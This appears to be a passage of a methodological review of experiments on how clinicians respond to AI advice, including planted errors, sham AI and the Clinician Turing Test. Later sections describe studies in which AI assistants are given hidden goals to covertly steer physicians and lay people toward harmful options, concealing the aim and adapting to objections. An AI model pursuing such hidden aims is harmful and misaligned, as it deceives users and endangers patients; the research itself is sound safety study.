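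Surprisingly, clinicians who knew the quality of their model were more accurate with the medium-quality model (69%) than with the high-quality one (66%). The medium-quality model may have had easier cases, because each of these conditions used a different group of patients. Only the two controls and the models of undisclosed quality shared the same patients. Gao and colleagues, however, take the result as a sign that the interaction between clinician and model matters more than the model's quality.

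In a trial of misleading advice, comparison with a sham arm can reveal harm that comparison with an unaided arm misses. In the invented trial, doctors were right 60% of the time alone, 63% with sham AI and 45% with adversarial AI. Adversarial AI lowered accuracy by 15 points compared with no advice and by 18 compared with the sham, because doctors with the sham gained 3 points from being more careful. A researcher studying how persuasive the advice was would use the 18-point figure. The 15-point figure would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether to install an AI, since its doctors would get the caution and the bad advice together.

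A sham AI is easy to make when the real one gives only a yes-or-no prediction or a risk score, but much harder when the real one is a language model. If a chatbot made random remarks about the man with chest pain, the doctor would soon notice. If it gave sensible general advice, such as a reminder to rule out dangerous causes first, the doctor might send the man to the emergency department because of it, and the chatbot would no longer be a sham.

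### Human advice

Doctors also get bad advice from colleagues. If they follow a cardiologist's mistaken note as readily as a mistaken AI, the problem is how they take advice in general, and warning them about AI will not remove it. To test this, *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases with written advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the experiment presented it as the output of an AI and the other half as the opinion of an experienced radiologist. Because the texts were the same, any difference between the halves had to come from the label.

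Radiologists rated the advice lower when they believed an AI had produced it, but the other physicians did not. Diagnostic accuracy depended heavily on whether the advice was right. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the others did about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group, although from the ratings alone we would have expected radiologists' distrust of AI to protect them from bad advice.

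The experiment found no significant difference between the labels, but the result rules out only a huge effect and leaves a moderate one possible. For the internal and emergency medicine physicians, the 95% confidence interval calculated from the published estimate runs from practically no effect to odds of a correct diagnosis almost twice as high under one label as under the other.

Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out an unaided arm. They argue that checking somebody else's answer is a different task from producing one's own, so comparing two kinds of advice is fairer than comparing advice with none. That makes sense for a question about labels, but without an unaided arm nobody can split the 40% into help from the accurate advice and harm from the inaccurate advice.

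The same gap affects their figures for individual doctors. They call physicians "susceptible" if they made the wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was inaccurate, as 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians did. But a physician with a 50% chance of getting each case wrong unaided would have a 25% chance of being labelled susceptible even if the advice had no effect. The cases included findings that doctors are known to overlook, such as abnormalities behind the heart, so some of these physicians would probably have been wrong without the advice.

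Experiments that change only the label on a fixed text leave out the differences between what a colleague and a language model would write. A newer experiment used AI-generated advice. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated this advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates regardless of the perceived source.

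The strength of this evidence depends on how the "perceived" source was determined. If the researchers assigned the labels at random, the similar adoption rates are good evidence that labels matter little, in line with the X-ray experiment. If the doctors guessed the source, the comparison is not randomised. A doctor who assumes that good advice comes from specialists will guess "specialist" when she likes the advice, and she will also be more likely to follow it. In either case, the safety of trusting an AI as much as a specialist depends on the quality of the AI's advice.

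### Telling AI advice from human advice

How often clinicians recognise AI writing, which breaks source blinding, depends on how researchers generate the text. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 clinicians with experience of post-traumatic stress disorder read case descriptions generated by several language models and judged whether AI had written them. When the researchers gave the models a plain request, clinicians attributed 77.8% of the cases to AI. With the full method, which built each case around a structured account of how the patient thinks, the figure fell to 14.7% overall and to zero for two of the large commercial models.

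These percentages do not measure how well clinicians tell AI text from human text. A clinician who assumed that humans had written everything would attribute no AI text to AI, just like one who was fooled by excellent imitations. Measuring that ability requires human-written texts too, so that researchers can count how often clinicians mistake them for AI. The clinicians also rated the full-method cases more than a point higher on a three-point scale than the plain ones. The texts that passed as human were the better ones, so clinicians may have been treating poor quality as a sign of AI, which would leave them unprepared for AI text that is well written but wrong.

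### The Clinician Turing Test

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania want to treat clinicians' inability to tell an AI's treatment plans from those of other clinicians as evidence that the AI is safe. Their approach is named after the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers alone. The AI, called AVA, recommends treatment for intensive care patients on ventilators who have both sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. The protocol, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS*, calls for 350 critical care clinicians from six American hospitals. Each reads nine vignettes and judges whether the attached treatment plans came from AVA or from the patients' own clinicians, which are equally likely.

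The main outcome is how often participants identify the source correctly, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. They also rate how safe and appropriate each plan is. The registry entry copied on Syfrah lists a start date of December 5, 2025, and an expected completion date of May 1, 2026. PAIR Center's *Improving Sepsis Care with AI-Based Clinical Decision Support*, the Pennsylvania group's project page, lists the study as still in progress.

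As an argument for safety, the test has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Clinicians cannot tell AVA's plans from those of human clinicians.
2. The human clinicians' plans are acceptably safe.
3. Therefore, AVA's plans are acceptably safe.

Finding no significant difference from 50% would be weak support for the claim that clinicians cannot tell the plans apart, because small studies often have too little data to detect a difference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports no significant difference between physicians with AI assistance and the AI alone. The physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times the AI's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 3.44. If the AI succeeded in 80% of cases, that interval would include physician success rates from 64% to 93%, which is too wide a range to show that the two performed equally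 well.

The Pennsylvania researchers avoid this mistake by planning an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers decide beforehand on the largest difference that would not matter, and conclude that two things are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, for example, the interval for the clinicians' accuracy would have to fall between 45% and 55%. A small study with a wide interval would fail this test, even though it could easily find no significant difference.

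Even a proper equivalence test concerns the average, which rare disasters barely affect. Suppose one AI plan in 50 contains a dangerous setting that every clinician recognises as a machine's error, and clinicians guess on all the other plans. They will identify the source correctly 50.5% of the time, well within the equivalence margin. If all participants review the same nine vignettes, with one AI plan for each, the study tests only nine AI plans, however many clinicians take part. An error that affects one AI plan in 50 has an 83% chance of appearing in none of them.

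Clinicians might also see that a plan is bad without knowing who made it. A doctor who notices an unsafe ventilator setting may well think that a tired colleague chose it. If AVA's plans were worse than the human ones but their flaws looked human, clinicians could still do no better than chance at guessing the source. The clinicians' ratings of safety and appropriateness are therefore more relevant to patients than the main outcome, although the protocol treats these ratings as secondary.

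The premise that the human plans are safe is also questionable. They are the treatments that patients received and, unlike a reference standard, they don't need experts to have judged them correct. PAIR Center itself says that practice in this field remains inconsistent between clinicians and hospitals despite evidence-based guidelines. If a tenth of the human plans were unsafe, an AI with the same proportion of unsafe plans could pass. Some people would accept that because the AI would be no worse than current care. Others would want a new system to meet a higher standard, particularly because an unsafe tendency in one AI could affect patients at every hospital that installs it, rather than only one doctor's patients.

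The conclusion does not follow from the premises if the AI and the reviewers tend to miss the same things. A system from the same group shows how this could happen. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) used records of more than 700,000 primary care visits to develop and test a model that predicts which diagnoses and orders other clinicians would enter for a patient. This approach did not require establishing the true diagnosis, which is often impossible in primary care. But if clinicians regularly overlook a common condition, it will be missing from the records and the model will learn to leave it out. A reviewer who tends to overlook the same condition will not notice that it is missing from the model's list. Streiffer and colleagues note that most diagnostic errors involve overlooked common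 diseases.

Ten clinicians each reviewed 80 visits without knowing whether the diagnoses and orders came from one of two versions of the model or from the original clinician. They marked every item they disagreed with and added anything missing, which measures quality more directly than asking them who wrote the list. The model's diagnoses were equivalent to the original clinicians', but the test did not establish equivalence for the orders. The margin for equivalence was one disputed or missing item per visit, so a model that averaged slightly less than one extra problem per visit could still have counted as equivalent. The count also gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary cholesterol test.

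An AI can also adopt a doctor's errors during a consultation. In a sample of 58 cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI had not seen the physician's answers, and in 48% when it had, even though it was told to disregard them. If the AI has partly copied the doctor, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

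The Pennsylvania researchers' protocol says that consistently indistinguishable recommendations would provide "a strong preclinical signal of safety and appropriateness", to inform decisions about whether to try the system in real care. It does not present the test as proof of safety. The test makes sense as a screening step because it puts no patient at risk and a poor result would be useful. If clinicians easily picked out AVA's plans because the ventilator settings looked strange, the developers would learn this before the system treated anyone. Calling a good result "strong" evidence is harder to justify, because the test could easily miss rare or shared errors. A good result would justify a trial in which clinicians make their own decisions with and without AVA's plans, and experts score those decisions against a standard that does not come from the treatments under comparison.

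## Advice with planted errors

In a planted-error trial, researchers put a mistake into AI advice, then give the altered version to some clinicians and the original to others. The researchers choose the cases and the mistakes, so they know where the advice is wrong. Both groups see the same patients, so any difference in their decisions beyond chance comes from the mistakes.

Advice can also go wrong in other ways.

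| Kind of bad advice | Where it appears | The man with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | Anywhere; someone must check the answers to find it | The model misreads his ECG |
| Planted error | In the cases the researchers chose | Researchers edit sound advice so that it misreports his ECG |
| Systematic bias | Whenever a certain kind of patient or finding comes up | The model underrates chest pain in everyone under 60 |
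| Deliberate steering | Wherever bad advice serves a goal | Someone has instructed the assistant to get him sent home |

A systematic bias can mislead clinicians, even though they could in principle learn to correct for it because it recurs in the same kind of patient. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% with a systematically biased model. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy was 63.9%, not a significant improvement. Barrit and colleagues treat covert steering as a separate hazard from such flaws.

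### Flawed diagnoses from ChatGPT

The 44-physician trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested planted errors in diagnostic advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led the trial. All the physicians practised in Pakistan and had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically.

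In Lahore University of Management Sciences' trial *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. All the physicians could consult the recommendations, ignore them or use conventional references. The registry record describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

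Three blinded physicians scored the answers. The overall score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the choice of the most likely diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The preprint gives these results:

| Score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
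| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the 11.6 and 14.4 points that plain subtraction gives. With only 22 physicians in each group, adjustment can easily change an estimate by this much. The errors clearly lowered scores with or without adjustment, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The two rows also overlap because the overall score includes points for the most likely diagnosis. That diagnosis earned at most 2 points in the plan that the AEA RCT Registry published before the trial, but up to 18 in the Lahore record. If physicians list one finding for and one against each of three diagnoses, it makes up 2 of 23 points under the registry plan and 18 of 30 under the Lahore record. Under the Lahore weighting, a wrong final diagnosis also makes the overall score much lower, so the overall result adds little independent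 evidence.

The most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer, 9 if it was a reasonable alternative and none if it was wrong. Half-right answers must have been rare, because scores varied almost as widely as they would have if every answer had earned full marks or nothing. The standard deviations were 42.5 percentage points with flawed advice and 28.9 with unaltered advice, compared with 42.6 and 29.3 if there had been no half marks. The average scores, including the 76.1% with flawed advice, are therefore close to the percentages of diagnoses that were correct. If every physician finished every case, the group with unaltered advice was right about 119 times in 132 and the group with flawed advice about 100 times.

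### The drop in the altered cases

The 14-point drop is an average over six cases, and the researchers altered the advice in only three. If the errors did no damage in the other three, the drop in the altered cases must have been twice as large:

(3 × 28 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 14

The confidence interval doubles too, to between about 17 and 39 points. The same calculation gives a drop of about 37 points for the most likely diagnosis.

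This assumes that the altered advice did not affect how physicians did in the unaltered cases. If it made them suspicious enough to reject sound advice, and this lowered their group's score by 4 points in each unaltered case, the drop in the altered cases was 24 points instead of 28. If suspicion instead made them more careful and raised the score by 4 points in each unaltered case, the drop was 32. Time pressure could also have affected the results, because physicians had about 12 minutes per case and working out why the advice contradicted a test result would have left less time for other patients. Researchers can check the assumption by comparing the groups on the three cases where both got the same advice.

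The physicians also didn't have to read the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% ignored the advice in the altered cases, its errors can't have influenced them, and the whole 28-point drop came from the physicians who read it. Their scores would have had to fall by 28 / 0.7 = 40 points. This is a rough estimate of the effect of reading a wrong answer, whereas the 14-point figure measures the effect of offering physicians advice that is wrong half the time.

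The comparison group had ChatGPT's advice and the trial had no group without AI, so some of the drop comes from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. The preprint describes the comparison group's advice as "error-free", but it was ChatGPT's unmodified output, and the registry record states only that it contained no deliberate errors. If ChatGPT was already wrong about one of the three cases where the researchers planted errors, both groups got bad advice on that case and the trial understates the effect. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the bias.

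### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Written cases leave out the patient, the equipment and other staff. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin for a patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

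Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each one, she chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. She then saw an AI's recommended doses on a screen and could revise her own. Finally, she said whether she would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves, with no real AI involved. Each physician got four safe and two unsafe recommendations, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The unsafe recommendations gave far too much or far too little of one or both treatments. One would have sharply increased the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves. Before the experiment, the researchers tried the cases on other doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* reports 93% agreement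 with the safe and unsafe ratings.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 54-point difference is a better measure of how well they recognised unsafe advice than the 83% alone, because a physician who stopped every recommendation would have scored 100% on the unsafe ones. Physicians probably stopped many of the safe recommendations out of ordinary disagreement, since their own first doses for the same patient varied widely.

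Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that clinicians rejected 92% of unsafe recommendations "vs 29% of safe ones". The 92% includes cases in which physicians did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% excludes such cases. Physicians asked for senior help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so including those requests would raise the figure for safe advice to between 36% and 65%. Many requests had little to do with the AI, since physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw its advice.

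These physicians caught bad advice more often than the results from Pakistan would suggest, but they had an easier task. The researchers did not hurry them and asked them about every recommendation, which prompted them to judge it. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had to notice errors unprompted while working on a diagnosis. The doses were also extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. But the researchers also told physicians that the AI had performed well on past patients' data, which gave them a reason to trust it.

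A physician can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. The average vasopressor dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. For example, a physician might choose 0.10, see an unsafe recommendation of 0.50, reject it and still raise her own dose to 0.18.

Eye-tracking glasses produced usable data for 19 of the 38 physicians. Their gaze settled on the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 960 times against 700 when it was safe. They did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, and they did not go back more often to the chart, the monitor or the mannequin. Festor and colleagues see no sign that physicians tried to work out why the advice was wrong. The physicians may not have needed to, because they had just examined the patient and the dose was extreme. They might notice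 a subtler error only if they went back to the chart.

For one of each physician's two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the physician not to stop it. Two of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, gave in and accepted the unsafe dose. Some of the others had already accepted the recommendation, so 5% slightly understates how often the nurse persuaded physicians who had tried to stop it.

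### Patient outcomes that contradict the AI

Physicians in both studies made their decisions without learning how the patients fared. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would spot an AI's mistake if they could see the patients' outcomes. They recruited 241 physicians online and analysed the answers of 105 in one experiment and 118 in another, after excluding those who failed attention checks.

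Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. In fact, the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and had no effect in either group in the second. Afterwards, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

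| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

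In the first experiment, the physicians' choices helped hide the mistake. The average physician gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. At the recovery rates in the table, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would think the AI had been right, but more patients recovered in the first group because she had treated more of them. To find the mistake, she had to compare only the patients who had received the drug, about 70% of whom recovered in each group.

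The mistake would have killed or harmed some of these patients if they had been real. If the average physician had treated everyone, about 7 more of the "less sensitive" patients would have recovered, but only 2 more of the others.

Each physician's evidence covered so few treated patients (27 in one group and 17 in the other) that recovery rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. But across physicians, these chance differences would have favoured each label about equally often, so they cannot explain why physicians on average rated the drug more effective in the "highly sensitive" group.

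In the second experiment, about 21 of 30 patients in each group recovered whatever the physicians did, so counting recoveries could not mislead the physicians in the same way. The average physician left 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered. Yet physicians gave the drug an average rating of 47 for this group.

The AI may not have caused all of the overrating. Vinas and colleagues explain that people often credit a treatment with recoveries it did not cause, especially when recovery is common. These physicians might have overrated the drug even without labels, and neither experiment had a group without labels to test this. But the false labels did produce a gap of about 20 points between the ratings for two groups of identical patients.

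Even after seeing all 60 outcomes, physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5, above the midpoint. Those who gave it lower ratings did not rely on its labels significantly less when deciding whom to treat. In one of Raji and Liu's models, people follow an algorithm less as they see it make more errors, but the physicians in this experiment apparently did not recognise the outcomes as evidence of an error.

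The task was much simpler than medical practice. Physicians had no history, examination or test results to check the label against, and could only give the drug or withhold it. The researchers also did not tell them whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues think most physicians assumed it had been, and might have given the outcomes more weight if they had known the system was experimental.

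### Testing people with good, mediocre and poor AI

Advice in planted-error studies is usually either right or wrong, but an AI that estimates a risk can be slightly wrong or very wrong. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied how 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses at Ohio State University performed as such an AI got worse. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. The cases were historical, according to the *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) from TDAI, one of the university's research institutes.

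*How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (Ohio State University, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked without AI on some patients, and on others they also saw the AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency, its annotations of relevant data, or both. More accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%.

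Good performance meant more concern for emergency patients and less for the others. On a scale that measures this difference, performance falls below zero if participants worry more about the stable patients than about those in danger, so it can fall by more than 100% without everybody getting the case wrong.

The annotations made little difference, even when they did not support the AI's prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that its influence "swept everything else away". This suggests that designers can't rely on showing the evidence to let users catch a mistake.

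Morey and colleagues argue that safety tests should include good, mediocre and poor AI performance, because an average can hide a dangerous failure. Suppose good predictions raise performance by 55% in nine cases out of ten, and a very bad prediction lowers it by 100% in the tenth. If all the cases start from the same level, the average gain is 0.9 × 55 − 0.1 × 100 = 39.5%, so the AI looks successful even though the tenth patient may die. Testing mediocre performance shows whether people's decisions get worse gradually as the AI's errors grow, or collapse once the errors reach a certain size. A hospital might notice a gradual decline in time to switch the system off.

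Nearly all the participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to experienced nurses, and the 12 licensed nurses are too few to settle the question. But the argument for testing a range of performance requires only that people sometimes follow an AI when it is badly wrong.

### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own, so critics can object that they tell us little about practice. They may be easier because researchers need errors that experts will agree are wrong, such as the extreme doses in the intensive care simulation, and because an inserted mistake may clash with the rest of the advice. They may be harder because researchers can select subtle mistakes, as the Pakistani trial did, whereas some of a model's own errors are absurd enough for any doctor to notice. Results from a set of planted errors therefore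 apply most directly to errors that are about as noticeable.

Planted errors are also usually more frequent. They appeared in half the cases in the flawed-advice group in Pakistan and in a third of those in the simulation. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez warns against generalising the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated.

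If an AI were wrong in 5% of cases instead of half, a 28-point drop per error would lower the average score by 1.4 points (0.05 × 28), compared with 14 in the trial. Doctors might be less watchful when errors are rare, but even if the drop per error grew to 50 points, the average would fall by only 2.5 points.

When errors are rare, vigilant physicians also stop more safe recommendations for each unsafe one they catch. If 10 of 1,000 dose recommendations were unsafe, and physicians stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as in the simulation, they would stop about 8 of the unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Few busy physicians would keep stopping so many safe recommendations, and as they stopped fewer, they might let more unsafe ones through.

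Researchers could avoid these problems by studying a model's natural errors, but they would need many more cases. At an error rate of 5%, only about 13 of the 264 decisions in the Pakistani trial would have involved wrong advice. Natural errors also tend to occur in difficult cases, where doctors would have struggled anyway. In an invented example, doctors working alone solve 80% of the cases that the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong. With the AI's advice, they solve 88% and 42%. The resulting 46-point gap overstates the harm from wrong advice, which is only 8 points. Another 30 points come from the difficulty of the cases, and 8 from the benefit of correct advice.

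An unaided group would show whether doctors erred because of the advice or because the cases were hard, if it saw the same cases and the researchers had a reliable answer for each. Planting errors also separates the two, because doctors with sound and flawed advice then face equally difficult cases. To make the errors more realistic, researchers could collect mistakes a model has actually made, then give some doctors the original answer and others a corrected version. The researchers would still know exactly where the advice was wrong, but they would have to decide how often doctors should see wrong advice.

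## Adversarial AI: an assistant instructed to mislead

An adversarial AI is an assistant that pursues a harmful goal, conceals it and adapts to the doctor's responses. Researchers set only the goal, and the assistant produces the text as it converses with the doctor. This differs from planting errors, where researchers choose the exact wrong text the doctor will read.

The target is a particular option that experts have judged harmful, such as sending the man with chest pain home for a week. Researchers fix it in advance so that they can count the doctors who choose it separately from those who make other mistakes. Concealment means that the assistant does not disclose the target. An assistant that announced it would argue for sending the man home, so that the doctor could test her own reasoning, would have the same target but would not be adversarial. Adaptation means that the assistant's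 replies depend on what the doctor writes. If she points out a change in the ECG that the assistant has falsely described as unchanged, it can respond to her objection, which a fixed text could not do.

The experiment is harder to control when the assistant adapts its replies to each doctor. Two doctors in the same condition read different advice, so researchers randomise the model's instruction rather than the advice itself. If the model sometimes fails to follow its instruction and gives sound advice, the results will understate the effect of misleading advice on the doctors who receive it. Researchers have to read the transcripts to find out how often this happened.

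A clinician's input to the AI can also be adversarial. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), AI models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average when they were given misleading reasoning from a simulated clinician. The drop was significant in 14 of 21 model variants.

### Hidden aims in advice to the public

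Before anyone tested physicians, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave 233 lay participants advice from an AI that might have a hidden aim. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises the published study. Participants rated four options for a personal decision, such as which weight-loss medication to choose or how to handle criticism at work. One option was designed to be the best in the circumstances. Participants then talked to one of three AIs and rated the options again. The first AI was neutral, the second had the hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of established influence tactics.

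The hidden aim shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Adding the tactics did not reliably increase the effect, so a hidden aim may be enough to make an assistant dangerous even if nobody has given it tactics for manipulating people.

Most participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful. In the emotional scenarios, 86.5% said this of one misaligned adviser, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one. Nonalgorithmic raises the question of what a health system learns from a survey that finds clinicians satisfied with an AI. If clinicians answered as these participants did, the results would hardly differ between a misaligned assistant and a neutral one.

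An earlier version of the study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), reports that people who talked to the neutral AI became more likely to prefer the best option. Part of the gap between the neutral and misaligned advisers therefore reflects the absence of this help, which can be separated from harm using the ratings people gave before the conversation.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments by Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The researchers gave a model a covert goal on a question of public policy, finance or health. In one condition they told it to use manipulative cues. In another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The control group read fixed information cards that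 also favoured one side. This control is close to what a clinical trial would need to isolate the effect of adaptation, because the cards and the model are both one-sided but only the model can reply.

The model was able to change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it succeeded. Counting such cues in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people decide. The results also differed between topics and countries, so physicians deciding about patients may not behave like the public.

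### The experiment with 225 physicians

Barrit and colleagues tested 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, posted in October 2026. All the physicians had expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with conditions such as severe head injuries and strokes, and all the cases came from that field.

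The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases with the help of an AI. Each used both the aligned and the adversarial version of the same model without knowing it. The experiment had 2,485 targeted decision points, or about 11 per physician.

| | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Neither (by subtraction) | 15% | 26% |
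| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 (9%) | 190 of 225 (84%) |

After adjustment, the difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51), which chance cannot plausibly explain. The interval extends 4 points either side of the estimate. It would have extended about 3 if the decisions had been independent and evenly divided between the conditions, so the analysis probably allowed for the similarity between decisions by the same physician.

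The figures for "neither" assume that no decision can be both correct and harmful. The "neither" group might include second-best but safe options, like the stress test within three days for the man with chest pain. It might also include dangerous mistakes other than the AI's target, or decisions that the physician left open. With adversarial AI, correct decisions fell by 58 points, while harmful ones rose by 47 and those that were neither rose by 11. The abstract does not explain the 11-point rise. It may have come from physicians who distrusted the advice and settled for a cautious compromise, in which case their caution partly protected the patients. It may instead have come from physicians whom the AI had confused into some other serious error, in which case 49% understates the harm.

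The share of physicians who made at least one harmful decision, 84%, depends on how many decisions each of them faced. Someone with a 2% chance of error per decision will almost certainly make at least one error in 200 decisions. For a single patient, the 49% matters more, even though the 84% is more striking.

The two percentages also suggest that harmful choices were unevenly spread among physicians. Physicians averaged about 5.5 decisions each in the adversarial condition. If every decision had carried an independent 49% chance of harm, only 2.5% of physicians, or about six people, would have avoided every harmful option, but 35 did. Some physicians may have been much harder to mislead than others, or may have completed fewer decisions or drawn cases in which the harmful option was less tempting.

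The decisions also came in sequence, which could produce the same pattern. Suppose a case has one decision about the diagnosis and three about treatment. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis may choose three harmful treatments that would all make sense if the diagnosis were right. She has made four harmful decisions, although the AI had to mislead her only once. A colleague who gets the diagnosis right may make four sound decisions. Researchers can prevent this by giving everyone the correct diagnosis before the treatment decisions, so that an earlier diagnostic mistake doesn't affect them. But then the experiment no longer shows how one early mistake can affect the rest of a patient's care.

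### What the physicians reported noticing

Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. Two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

The 74% applies only to physicians whom the AI had misled at least once. The 35 who avoided every harmful option may have been more alert, but the abstract does not give their answers. Depending on how many of those 35 noticed something, between 49 (22%) and 84 (37%) of all 225 physicians did. The abstract also gives no comparable count for the aligned AI, so it is unclear how many of the 49 were responding to the steering.

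Even so, all 49 made at least one harmful decision. Perhaps they noticed something odd only afterwards, or noticed it in time but still found the particular recommendation convincing. The number who reported doubts also depends on the wording of the question, since few physicians might mention a vague doubt if asked only for general comments on the assistant. Barrit and colleagues do not explain in the abstract how or when they asked.

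It also does not describe a debriefing, although these physicians treat patients like those in the cases. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed their participants with a video and a written explanation, then gave them a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood.

### How much of the gap is harm

The abstract mentions no group of physicians deciding without AI. The 47-point difference therefore includes whatever help the aligned AI gave.

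The aligned AI was probably more helpful than an ordinary assistant, too, because the researchers had instructed it to steer physicians towards options that experts had already judged correct. A hospital's assistant has to work out the right option and will sometimes fail. The experiment compares something close to the best possible AI with a deliberately bad one, and the tools that physicians normally use lie somewhere in between.

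How much this matters depends on how often the physicians would have chosen the harmful options without any AI.

| Harmful decisions without AI (assumed) | Prevented by aligned AI | Added by adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 points | 44 points |
| 10% | 8 points | 39 points |
| 20% | 18 points | 29 points |
| 30% | 28 points | 19 points |

Physicians working alone would have to choose the harmful option in more than a quarter of decisions for harm from the adversarial AI to make up less than half of the gap. That would be a poor record for specialists in their own field, though it is possible if the experts deliberately picked harmful options that were tempting. Physicians would have to choose the harmful option about half the time for the AI to have done no harm, whereas someone guessing at random among three options, one of them harmful, would choose it only a third of the time. Without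 a control group, the amount of harm is uncertain, but it was almost certainly large.

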